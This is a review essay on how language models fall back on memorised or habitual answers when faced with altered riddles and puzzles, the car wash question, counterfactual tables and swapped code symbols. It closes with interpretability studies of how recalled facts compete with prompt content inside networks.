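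The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers looked for altered puzzles that models got wrong, but kept a context-shifted version only if the model that wrote it could solve it. If puzzles vary in difficulty, the first filter selects harder ones and the second selects easier ones, so some gap would appear even if the wording made no difference. GPT-4o gained the most despite having no part in the rewriting, but a puzzle that is easy for o1 is probably easier for GPT-4o too. A fairer test would keep every rewritten puzzle that preserves the logic, whether or not any model can solve it.

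On these 64 puzzles, o3 did no worse on the altered versions (75%) than on the originals (73%). It scored another 5 points higher on the context-shifted versions, a difference of only about three puzzles. We can't conclude from these figures that o3's drop on the full set of 97 came from the other 33 puzzles, because the two tables don't match. A score of 87.6% on the 97 originals means 85 correct answers, and 73% of 64 means about 47, which would leave 38 correct answers for 33 puzzles. The tables must therefore come from different runs or different grading.

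Rewording the problems did not remove all the errors. On the context-shifted versions, o1 recovered only 9 of the 27 points it had lost between the originals and the altered versions, and seven of the nine models still did better on the difficult originals than on the reworded easy problems. The originals may be a poor baseline, however, because a model that remembers a solution doesn't have to find it. The models may also have recognised the type of problem despite the new wording. *Beyond Memorization* (2026), a study of puzzles about who knows what, argues that newer models seem to succeed by reducing a problem to a familiar structure, which a simple contrast between memorising and reasoning is too coarse to describe. With football fans in place of chameleons, for example, a model could still connect the rule about changing sides with the invariant.

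### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues found a similar drop in more recent systems when they tested nine models on 30 pairs of riddles. The models answered 84.9% of the originals correctly and 50.7% of the altered versions. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they treated the question as a trick when a literal answer would do.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave the riddles to 100 adults at Princeton University. Each person answered six of them on paper, with no time limit, and briefly explained the answers. Unlike the models, people did better on the altered versions, with 80.5% correct compared with 50.5% on the originals. People looked for a trick in 63.3% of the originals but only 11.6% of the altered riddles, while the models looked for one in 82.7% and 49.7%, respectively.

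The human results are good evidence that the altered riddles are easy in themselves. They are weaker evidence on whether people resist a memorised answer better than models do, because most participants probably had no such answer to resist. The researchers excluded eight responses from people who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had very likely been trained on many of the originals. For a closer comparison, researchers could first teach people the originals and their solutions, then test them on the altered versions some time later.

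The conditions also differed, with thinking mode off and a prompt that asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. This left the models little room to work through the problem, so the scores reflect their immediate responses. The same models might do better if they reasoned first.

Two of the best models on the originals scored very differently on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 97.7% of the originals but only 34.6% of the altered riddles, the lowest score among the nine models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 96.0% and 86.0%. The researchers estimate that Claude looked for a trick in about 78% of its answers to altered riddles and Gemini in about 3%. A model without thinking mode can evidently do well on both kinds of riddle, so next-word prediction doesn't make default errors unavoidable. The scores don't show why the two models differed. Google may have trained Gemini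 on altered riddles, or Gemini may be better at using the words that changed.

### Phantom Recall

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, started from 25 logic puzzles and riddles and wrote 149 altered versions by hand. Most of the changes were to numbers or conditions, and many made the answer trivial. The prompts asked the models to reason step by step, so unlike the models in the riddle study, these had room to work. Three people graded the answers of six commercial models:

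| Model | Correct answers (of 149) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |

The paper describes the models as nearly perfect on the original puzzles and worse than people on the altered ones, but it gives no scores for either comparison. It also has no context-shifted version, which would show whether the models could solve the same problems in other words. Some of the 25 starting puzzles were new riddles that the researchers had ChatGPT generate for variety, so the models can't have memorised them. The totals are consistent with errors caused by memory, but they would look much the same if the altered puzzles were hard or confusing for other reasons.

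The grading was also strict. Answers counted as correct only if they matched the intended one in meaning, even if they were plausible. In one riddle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet, and the intended answer is that the dog is bald. The researchers revised puzzles when a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended. But Fascendini and colleagues accepted such answers in their main results, so they probably counted fewer reasonable responses as errors.

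Individual responses are again more informative than the totals. In the original version of one puzzle, three ants start at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. They avoid a collision only if they all walk clockwise or all walk anticlockwise, which is two of the eight equally likely combinations, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all walk the same way and the probability is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4.

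One of the three responses stated that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction". It took the changed words for a mistake in a copy of the original, as in the worked example of Bayes' rule. That reading is fairly reasonable, since nobody can pick at random from a single option. The example clearly illustrates how a model can end up solving the original problem, but the awkward phrase makes it a weak test of whether the model can solve the altered one.

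In another puzzle, a condemned man must choose between three rooms, which contain raging fires, armed shooters, and lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions' room, because the lions must be dead. In the altered version, the lions have gone without food for only three days, and the fires are in fireplaces. All three models still chose the lions' room, on the grounds that lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous after three days. Their answers repeated the new number, so the models had processed it, but they generated a false claim about lions to fit the usual answer.

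Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a longer prompt on five smaller open models, instructing them to read the problem twice, check the result, and avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points. Because the prompt combined several instructions, it's unclear which one helped. A gain from the ban on memorised solutions would support the idea that memory had been interfering, but reading a problem twice could help with almost any kind of error.

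### Memory as the cause

Fascendini and colleagues tested the role of memory more directly by giving each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asking it to continue the text word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, the highest rate among the nine models. All nine could complete the riddle about an echo, which begins "I speak without a mouth", but there were others that no model could complete.

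The researchers then compared how well a model recalled each riddle with how accurately it answered the original and altered versions. Each standard deviation of additional recall went with 43% higher odds of a correct answer on the original and 24% lower odds on the altered version. A 24% drop in odds would lower a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle to about 43%.

A similar pattern appears across models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5 recited the fewest riddles, one to three out of 30 each, and had the three lowest scores on the originals. On the altered versions, they came second, third and fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

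Memory probably plays some part in these results, because general ability should help with both versions. But the results are correlations, and the riddles that models recall best are also the most widely shared. These riddles may differ from the others in ways that make their altered versions harder. The statistical analysis partly addresses this by accounting for differences in the riddles' overall difficulty. The effect is also modest compared with the average drop of 34 points, perhaps partly because the test measures recall of the question rather than the answer. A model can answer that the cowboy's horse is called Friday without being able to recite the riddle.

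Memory cannot be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles, yet their scores on the altered versions were more than 50 points apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite the originals but still gave the literal answer when the riddle called for it. General ability also matters. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) compared 23 models on 158 simple problems and subtly modified versions of them. Scores often fell by more than half, but models that did well on the originals also tended to do well on the modified versions (a correlation of 0.72). If models differed only in how well they remembered the originals, we would expect a negative correlation.

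A model can also give the same wrong answers because of what it expects from a whole class of texts, even if it doesn't remember a particular one. It might look for a trick because riddles usually have one, even if it had never seen this riddle before. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity with altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from examples. Some of the models' answers contradicted the altered examples. According to the paper, the models may have memorised the published solutions or filled in patterns from languages common in their training text, but it doesn't try to determine which. It suggests follow-up tests with freshly written puzzles, which have no published solutions.

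A decisive experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one on text that includes a puzzle and its solution and the other on the same text with every copy removed. If only the first model gave the usual answer to the altered version, memory of that puzzle would have to be the cause. None of these studies ran this experiment, and only the developers could run it on the commercial models.

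## Rules of thumb and known facts that override the prompt

A model can make a default error without having memorised any particular text. It may have learned a rule of thumb from thousands of unrelated passages, such as walking to nearby places, and apply it even when an unmentioned fact makes walking useless. It may also have learned a fact, such as the capital of a country, and use it despite being prompted to assume something else.

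### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Hacker News thread about the post drew 943 comments. Some of them brought up the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In this context, it is the difficulty of working out which of countless unstated facts matter to the case at hand.

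The question was not based on a famous one, so models had no well-known answer to copy. But advice to walk short distances is common, and people presumably seldom write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, since every reader knows that. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to salience bias, because the prompt gives the distance as a number but leaves the need for the car implicit. Salience bias describes the error well but doesn't explain why a number should affect the answer more than an obvious requirement does.

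Within days, Opper, a company that connects customers to many developers' models, tried the question on 53 of them. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that 42 chose "walk" on a single attempt. He then asked each model ten times. Five models chose "drive" every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 33 never did, and the other 15 varied.

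The models also had to give a reason. In most wrong answers, the reason was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. A few wrong answers came close to recognising that the car had to be at the wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Some correct answers gave reasons unrelated to the car. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later attempts, it made the same argument but chose walking every time.

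Opper also had the survey company Rapidata put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten attempts. Opper's account is the only source for the survey result, and we don't know how carefully the participants read the question. Some may have found it odd rather than hard, since asking whether to walk implies that walking would work, and they might have supposed that the car was already at the car wash. The models could have made the same assumption, but the reasons they gave about fuel and exercise suggest that most did not.

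The text around the question can matter as much as the question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the car wash 100 metres away and a prompt based on STAR, a framework for structuring answers common in job interviews. With the framework alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 attempts of a verification run. When the same framework was part of a longer prompt like those in commercial products, it recommended driving in 6 of 20 attempts with one version and in none of 20 with another. The model therefore had the necessary knowledge, but text unrelated to cars affected whether it used it. Only two of the six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be there. Five other responses mentioned this and still didn't recommend driving.

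### How distance and the need for the car combine

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly models lean towards walking as the distance changes. They used seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so they could compute probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. After each prompt they added a fixed marker for the final answer and calculated the log-odds

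s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive s means the model favours walking. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual for model probabilities, each unit of s multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. The models wrote no text before answering, so s reflects an immediate preference.

The researchers placed the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is correct at all of them. As a control they asked about going for coffee, where it makes sense to walk to a nearby shop and drive to a distant one. If the need for the car governed the decision, s would stay below zero at every distance and the car wash curve would be flat. If the need for the car were only one influence among others, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower:

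s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance, and δ is a negative number that measures how much the need for the car counts.

The results fit the second description. The two curves had similar shapes in every model, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the average δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1.

| Model | s for coffee at 10 m | s for car wash at 10 m | Average δ | First tested distance with driving preferred: coffee | First tested distance with driving preferred: car wash |
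|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B, for example, prefers driving to the coffee shop at distances of 5 kilometres or more, and to the car wash at 2 kilometres or more. It takes the need for the car into account, but at 10 metres it still favours walking to the car wash by more than 100 to 1. Qwen3-4B gives the need for the car the most weight of any model, changing the odds by a factor of about 24,000, but it still recommends walking because its preference for walking short distances is even stronger.

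GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the only one to favour driving when the car wash was 100 metres away, in all six phrasings of the question. Its δ of −2.5 is almost the same as that of Qwen3.5-27B, which got all six wrong, but GPT-OSS-120B starts with a weaker default towards walking. Counting only the two possible answers, it gives walking a probability of just 71% even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small push towards driving is enough to change its answer. Its car wash curve still falls as the distance grows, as the other models' curves do, so it answers correctly because its default towards walking is weak rather than because it treats the car as essential.

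A correct answer that depends on such a balance may become incorrect when the format changes. In Wunderlich's test, which asked for a reason and put the car wash 50 metres away, the same model chose driving in one of ten attempts.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule in log-odds, which adds evidence to a prior. Here the distance sets the prior, and the need for the car is evidence against it. A strict requirement should outweigh any distance, just as a stated cipher shift should rule out every decoding but one. In these models, the requirement adds only a limited amount of evidence, so a strong enough habit can outweigh it.

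The shift is less constant than the formula suggests. For Qwen3-8B it is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances, so the need for the car may flatten the curve somewhat as well as lower it. The correlations don't show this, because a curve half as steep as another still correlates with it perfectly. Even so, no model's curve was flat, and six of the seven crossed from walking to driving, which is enough to reject the idea that the requirement governs the decision.

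Li and colleagues repeated the sweep with trips to a petrol station to fill up and to a tyre shop to replace a flat tyre, and again found similarly shaped curves. The tyre scenario is a doubtful test because they count driving as the correct answer, although elsewhere in the paper they list driving on a flat tyre as something a person shouldn't do.

Models don't always follow the rule of thumb. Another sweep varied the price at a cheaper business that could not provide the service the user needed, and five of six models rejected the business at every price. When the question was how to get a heavy purchase home, four of the six took the weight into account at every distance. The curves again had similar shapes with and without the requirement, but here the requirement usually had a large enough effect to decide the answer.

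### Other unstated requirements

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. In 142 of the prompts, a tempting option fails because of an unstated requirement. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers. On a sample of 300 responses, two human annotators agreed with the grading 89.7% of the time on average.

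| Type of requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | A car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The chosen means must be able to do the job | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | The car must not have a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The business must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| A step or opening time must fit | The shop may be closed | 81.7% |

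The first type was the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored 99.4% when the question was whether the means could do the job but only 60.6% when an object had to be present. Scores on the latter ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-OSS-120B, which had passed the car wash sweep, scored 31.7%.

One possible reason is that the obstacle is easier to notice when it affects the tempting action itself. Carrying a sofa across town is impossible, whereas walking to a car wash is possible but defeats the purpose of the trip. However, the researchers combined this second type of requirement only with prompts that made an option attractive because it was near or quick. Nearness was the most misleading attraction in the benchmark overall (74.0% accuracy, against at least 83.3% for the others), so part of the low score may come from the attraction rather than the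 requirement.

For 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote versions with a strong, a medium and a weak attraction. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or about two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% and then 84.3% as the attraction weakened. This fits the distance sweep, but it doesn't show that the models noticed the requirement more often, because driving is the usual answer at two miles and a model can give it without considering why the car has to be there. In CORE-100, a later set of paired prompts by the same researchers, models often made the opposite error and applied a requirement that was no longer there.

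Both the benchmark and Opper's test predate the leading models of autumn 2026. The car wash question has become famous since February, so a newer model that answers "drive" may have learned the answer from discussions of it. Less familiar questions with the same structure are now a better test.

### Altered facts in tables and documents

Unlike the car wash prompt, which leaves out the deciding fact, a prompt with a counterfactual premise states it, and the model is supposed to accept it even though it contradicts what the model has learned. Companies have reason to want this because a database may contain private corrections, recent changes or a hypothetical plan, and a model that answers from memory will then be wrong about that data.

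Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested ten models on a database of football clubs, players and transfers. They made a copy with the same structure but changed selected facts, including national capitals, club stadiums and players' citizenship and dates of birth. If a table in the altered copy listed Lisbon as the capital of Norway (an invented example), Lisbon would be the correct answer. Wang and Liu told the models to use only the tables in the prompt, but didn't tell them whether the facts were real.

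The 214 pairs of questions fall into three levels. At the first level, the answer is in one row of one table. At the second, the model has to follow links between tables, for instance from a player to his country and on to its capital. At the third, it must first work out which rows matter, for instance by finding a player's latest transfer before a given date. The table shows accuracy for five of the ten models, first on the original database and then on the altered one.

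| Model | One row | Linked tables | Selecting or comparing rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4% → 100% | 94.9% → 88.6% | 94.6% → 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% → 100% | 94.9% → 84.8% | 77.0% → 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% → 96.7% | 89.9% → 69.6% | 66.2% → 55.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.7% → 98.4% | 92.4% → 72.2% | 59.5% → 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.5% → 68.9% | 78.5% → 35.4% | 40.5% → 31.1% |

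The better models had almost no trouble reading a single altered fact from a table, even when they must have known the real one. Their accuracy fell when they had to use such facts in several steps. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the accuracy gap between the original and altered databases grew from 0 percentage points at the first difficulty level to 10.1 at the second and 18.9 at the third. Wang and Liu conclude that the gap widens as the questions get harder, but GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose gap grew at each level. Six models had their largest gap at the second level. Weaker models answered so few of the hardest questions correctly with the original data that their scores had little room to fall.

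Such a gap can arise in two ways. The real fact may interfere, so that the model answers Oslo when the table lists Lisbon. Or the model may have relied on memory when it couldn't find the answer in the tables, which gives the right answer with the original data but not with the altered data. Only interference is a default error, though both lower the score by the same amount. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found many that cited real-world knowledge, which suggests interference. Counting how many wrong answers matched the original database would be more informative, but they left that for future work.

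Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, did make such a count, though with a different kind of alteration. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Written rules kept each version coherent; for example, the dead and injured still added up to the number of casualties.

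On questions that required reasoning and whose answer changed with the details, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the fictitious documents. The largest drop for any model on a single type of question was 15.7 points. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these questions matched the real-world fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine on the fictitious documents, gave the real-world answer in 2.0% of its errors.

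This is good evidence that the models weren't simply reciting the original answers. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a prompt contradicts a known fact, because a fully fictitious document contains little that would trigger a memorised fact. An article about an invented space programme, with invented astronauts and dates, has no name that should make a model recall Apollo. The drop could be mostly because the models could no longer use remembered facts to help them answer, and familiar names may also make a text easier to follow.

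Documents with only some details replaced are closer to a real conflict because they combine familiar names with unfamiliar facts. As the researchers replaced more details, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. Losing help from prior knowledge can't easily explain the recovery alone, since a fully invented document offers the least such help. The recovery would make sense if the remaining real names had been interfering, although a mixture of real and invented details might also be confusing in itself.

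### Symbols with swapped meanings

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used computer programs to separate conflict with prior knowledge from unfamiliarity. Each prompt contained a program and the complete rules for a small version of the programming language C. The model had to work out the final value of every variable.

In one version, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that + meant subtraction, − meant addition, and < meant "greater than". In another, symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which very few people have seen, replaced the usual ones. Both versions require the model to follow the supplied rules, but only the swapped symbols have a familiar meaning that contradicts those rules.

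In an example of our own, a short program sets n to 1 and then adds 1 to n for as long as n < 5. In ordinary C, n ends at 5. If the prompt swaps the meanings of < and >, the loop runs only while n is greater than 5, so it never starts. The value of n stays at 1, and answering 5 would be a default error.

The table shows results for six of the eleven models on 162 programs that people adapted from coding exercises. The researchers wrote the rules in two formal notations, and each cell gives the accuracy with one and then the other.

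| Model | Ordinary meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to reason step by step | 78% / 65% | 38% / 27% | 2% / 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 93% / 95% | 72% / 77% | 21% / 3% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% / 98% | 82% / 86% | 71% / 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% / 100% | 84% / 95% | 41% / 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% / 100% | 94% / 99% | 79% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 99% | 94% / 100% | 97% / 98% |

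Swapped meanings hurt every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro more than unfamiliar symbols did. If the only difficulty were learning new rules from the prompt, the unfamiliar symbols should have been at least as hard. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence of interference than the drop with altered tables. Most of the models could also read the formal rules, including the swapped ones, since they matched them to plain English descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice test.

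The conflict alone doesn't determine the size of the effect, though. QwQ 32B solved 71% of the swapped programs with one notation and 7% of the same programs, with the same swaps, with the other. The second notation divides each calculation into smaller steps and has more rules for each construct, which may give the model more chances to make a mistake. The accuracy figures also don't show how many wrong answers were the values that ordinary C would produce, so some of the failures may have been other mistakes.

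Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores show that a model can follow rules that contradict a very common convention. It did worse on randomly generated programs, which had a median length of 794 lines, compared with 19 for the human-written ones. It solved 69% of these longer programs even with ordinary meanings. With unfamiliar symbols it solved 49% or 47%, and with swapped ones 26% or 39%, depending on the notation.

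### Open-ended what-if questions

A counterfactual question can also call for a long answer with no single correct conclusion. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 of these questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. A good answer might discuss slower growth of the mobile internet or the rise of other portable devices. A default error would be to slip back into describing a world full of smartphones.

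The researchers had GPT-5.4 break each answer into claims and links between causes and effects. The overall score was the average of the share of these links that the answer supported and a score on criteria written for each question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, with 64.62 out of 100. Human ratings correlated well with the automatic ones (0.83), and using a Claude model as the judge didn't change the ranking.

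The researchers then classified the faults in answers that scored below 60, and an answer could have more than one. Across the models, 14.5% to 38.8% of these weak answers departed from the premise, and 49.3% to 70.3% had gaps in the chain from cause to effect. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of each fault. A departure from the premise didn't have to be a return to the real world, so default errors affected at most a minority of the weak answers.

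This may understate how often a known fact overrides a premise elsewhere, because the questions came from websites such as *xkcd What If* and *AlternateHistory*, where people imagine altered worlds at length. Texts of this kind normally take premises that contradict reality seriously. A model trained on such discussions therefore has a familiar pattern to follow, but it has no such pattern when an ordinary-looking table gives the wrong capital for Norway.

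### Whether one explanation covers both kinds

In both the car wash question and the swapped symbols, the usual answer conflicts with a fact that should override it. The prompt states that fact when symbols are swapped, so the model only has to apply it, whereas in the car wash question the model has to think of the fact itself and then give it enough weight. If failing to think of the fact were the main cause of the car wash error, stating it should remove most such errors. Li and colleagues report that adding a clause stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on CORE-100 from 80% to 97%, while an equally long irrelevant clause made no difference. Many errors on unstated requirements therefore seem to happen because the model doesn't use the fact at all.

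That can't explain the swapped symbols, since the rules were already in the prompt. But the model has to override a symbol's usual meaning every time it appears, whereas advice about the car wash takes one decision. If a model applies a swapped rule correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get through a program with 20 such steps only 36% of the time. The same reasoning would explain why models could read one altered fact from a table but did worse when they had to follow links. Ordinary slips also add up over many steps, so the comparison with unfamiliar symbols is essential. Those programs had just as many steps, and most models solved far more of them.

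Log-odds can describe both kinds of error. The usual answer starts with an advantage that the deciding fact has to overcome, whether the prompt states that fact or leaves it out. For the car wash, Li and colleagues measured both the advantage and the fact's effect, and their sum predicts the models' choices fairly well. For counterfactual premises, the evidence is mostly accuracy scores, which are compatible with this account but don't test it directly. The account also doesn't fit the errors that Tighidet and colleagues counted, since at least 96% of them were something other than the real-world answer. Those models had trouble reasoning about unfamiliar material, rather than a preference for the familiar answer.

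Researchers could test this directly by applying the distance sweep's method to altered tables. They could keep the question and layout fixed, vary how well known the real fact is, and record the log-odds between the real answer and the one in the table. If known facts override the table, one that moves the capital of France should cause more errors than one that moves the capital of a small island state, just as a nearby car wash causes more errors than a distant one. If it made no difference how well known the fact was, the errors would more likely come from the model losing track of the tables.

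## How the usual answer and the prompt compete inside the network

If known facts override a prompt, well-known facts should do so more often than obscure ones. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested this on 31 models. Each prompt stated a wrong capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the country's capital. In 17 of the models, the real capital was clearly more likely to be the answer when the country's name was common in text. In some others, including the largest, Qwen3-32B, the name's frequency made no difference. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more text may know even obscure capitals too well for frequency to matter, though the word counts used in the study may also be a poor match for the models' training data.

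These are all open-weight models, so researchers can follow the two competing answers through the network and change its intermediate results to see how that affects the output.

### Layers and output scores

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. The version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights has 32. Each layer makes two additions to the list at every position:

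xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the list after layer l. The term aₗ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention has several heads that run in parallel, and each calculates how much information to take from each earlier token. The term mₗ comes from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token it could write next. At a temperature of 1, a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the difference between two logits is the natural log of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit of "Warsaw" is 2 higher than that of "London", "Warsaw" is about 7.4 times as probable.

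A method called the logit lens applies this last conversion to the list after an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped there. The method is least reliable in the early layers.

### Recalled facts and statements in the prompt

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used the logit lens on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The next word can be "Google", copied from the prompt, or "Apple", recalled from training. GPT-2 small preferred the prompt's word in 96% of 10,000 cases, and Pythia 6.9B, a larger open model, did so in about 70%. These models mostly followed the prompt instead of defaulting to the usual answer, but the study still shows how a network can resolve such a conflict.

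In GPT-2, the first five layers hardly favoured either answer. In later layers, the prompt's word scored higher, and attention contributed more to its lead than the MLPs did. Two heads near the end of the network shifted the prediction towards the fact. They attended mainly to the word "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple".

To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers multiplied the weight they give to the prompt's word by five. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50% in GPT-2, and a similar change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%. The prompt and the rest of the network stayed the same, so this is evidence that the heads caused the change, but it only shows that they can change the answer when boosted. Removing the two GPT-2 heads is more informative about their normal role. This lowered the share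 of factual answers from 4.1% to 0.7%, so the heads contributed to the few factual answers that GPT-2 gave.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur et al., 2025) confirmed most of these findings on the same two models but also found problems with the prompts. Even without the redefinition, GPT-2's top answer was the real fact in only 5,179 of the 10,000 cases, so many of the others may have involved no real competition. Many prompts also contained the answer, because they asked who made products such as the Honda Aviator or Microsoft Office 2007. Boosting the two heads made the fact win mainly in subject areas where such names are common.

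Changing the prompt worked about as well as changing the network. When the second sentence was a question, so that GPT-2 could not repeat the first, its share of factual answers rose from 5% to 50%. When the two heads were boosted as well, it almost never gave the prompt's word. But on more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts, it then gave neither the fact nor the prompt's word, which supports the idea that these heads suppress the prompt's word without supplying the fact.

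The intervention had a much smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Boosting two heads that favoured the fact, or switching off the one that most favoured the prompt's word, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The newer model may use more heads for this, or the logit lens may miss the heads that matter.

Later studies support the finding that the competition takes place late in the network. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the real capital and the one in the prompt separate clearly only in the second half of the network, in every model family they tested. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that in models that process images, a few heads in the upper layers resolve conflicts between a picture and learned knowledge. However, a late rise in a token's probability is not alone a sign of memory. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical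 and Internal Levels* (2026) finds the same sharp rise for memorised and unmemorised text, although memorised tokens reach higher probabilities.

Irrelevant text in the prompt can also change whether a model gives its usual answer or the one in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues placed a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. Pythia 2.8B then gave the false capital 93% of the time instead of 29%, while some Qwen and Ministral models gave it less often. The passage is not evidence about capitals, so a purely Bayesian account, in which only evidence changes the odds, can't explain these shifts.

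### Signals that the network uses on its own

Altering an internal value can change a model's answer even if that value normally has little influence on it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, designed an experiment to distinguish such values from those that normally influence the answer. They kept a false claim fixed and varied its authority. One prompt stated that the grass is "definitely purple", and another mentioned an "unverified rumor" that it is. Qwen2.5-7B gave the claimed colour for 90% of the firm statements and 14% of the rumours.

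The researchers then looked for a direction, a fixed pattern of change in the network's internal numbers, that distinguishes firm statements from rumours. They used only prompts in which the claim was true, so that the direction would not simply separate one answer from the other. When they added four times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to the rumour prompts' internal numbers, the share of answers giving the claimed colour rose from 14% to 76%. The direction can therefore control the answer, but only with a change several times larger than the usual difference.

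So they also exchanged the values that occur naturally. For a rumour prompt, the change is

h′ = h + (z_firm − z_rumour) × s

where h is the internal list of numbers, s is the direction, and each z is a prompt's own value along it. The rest of the list stays the same. They made the reverse change to the firm prompt and repeated both at eight layers.

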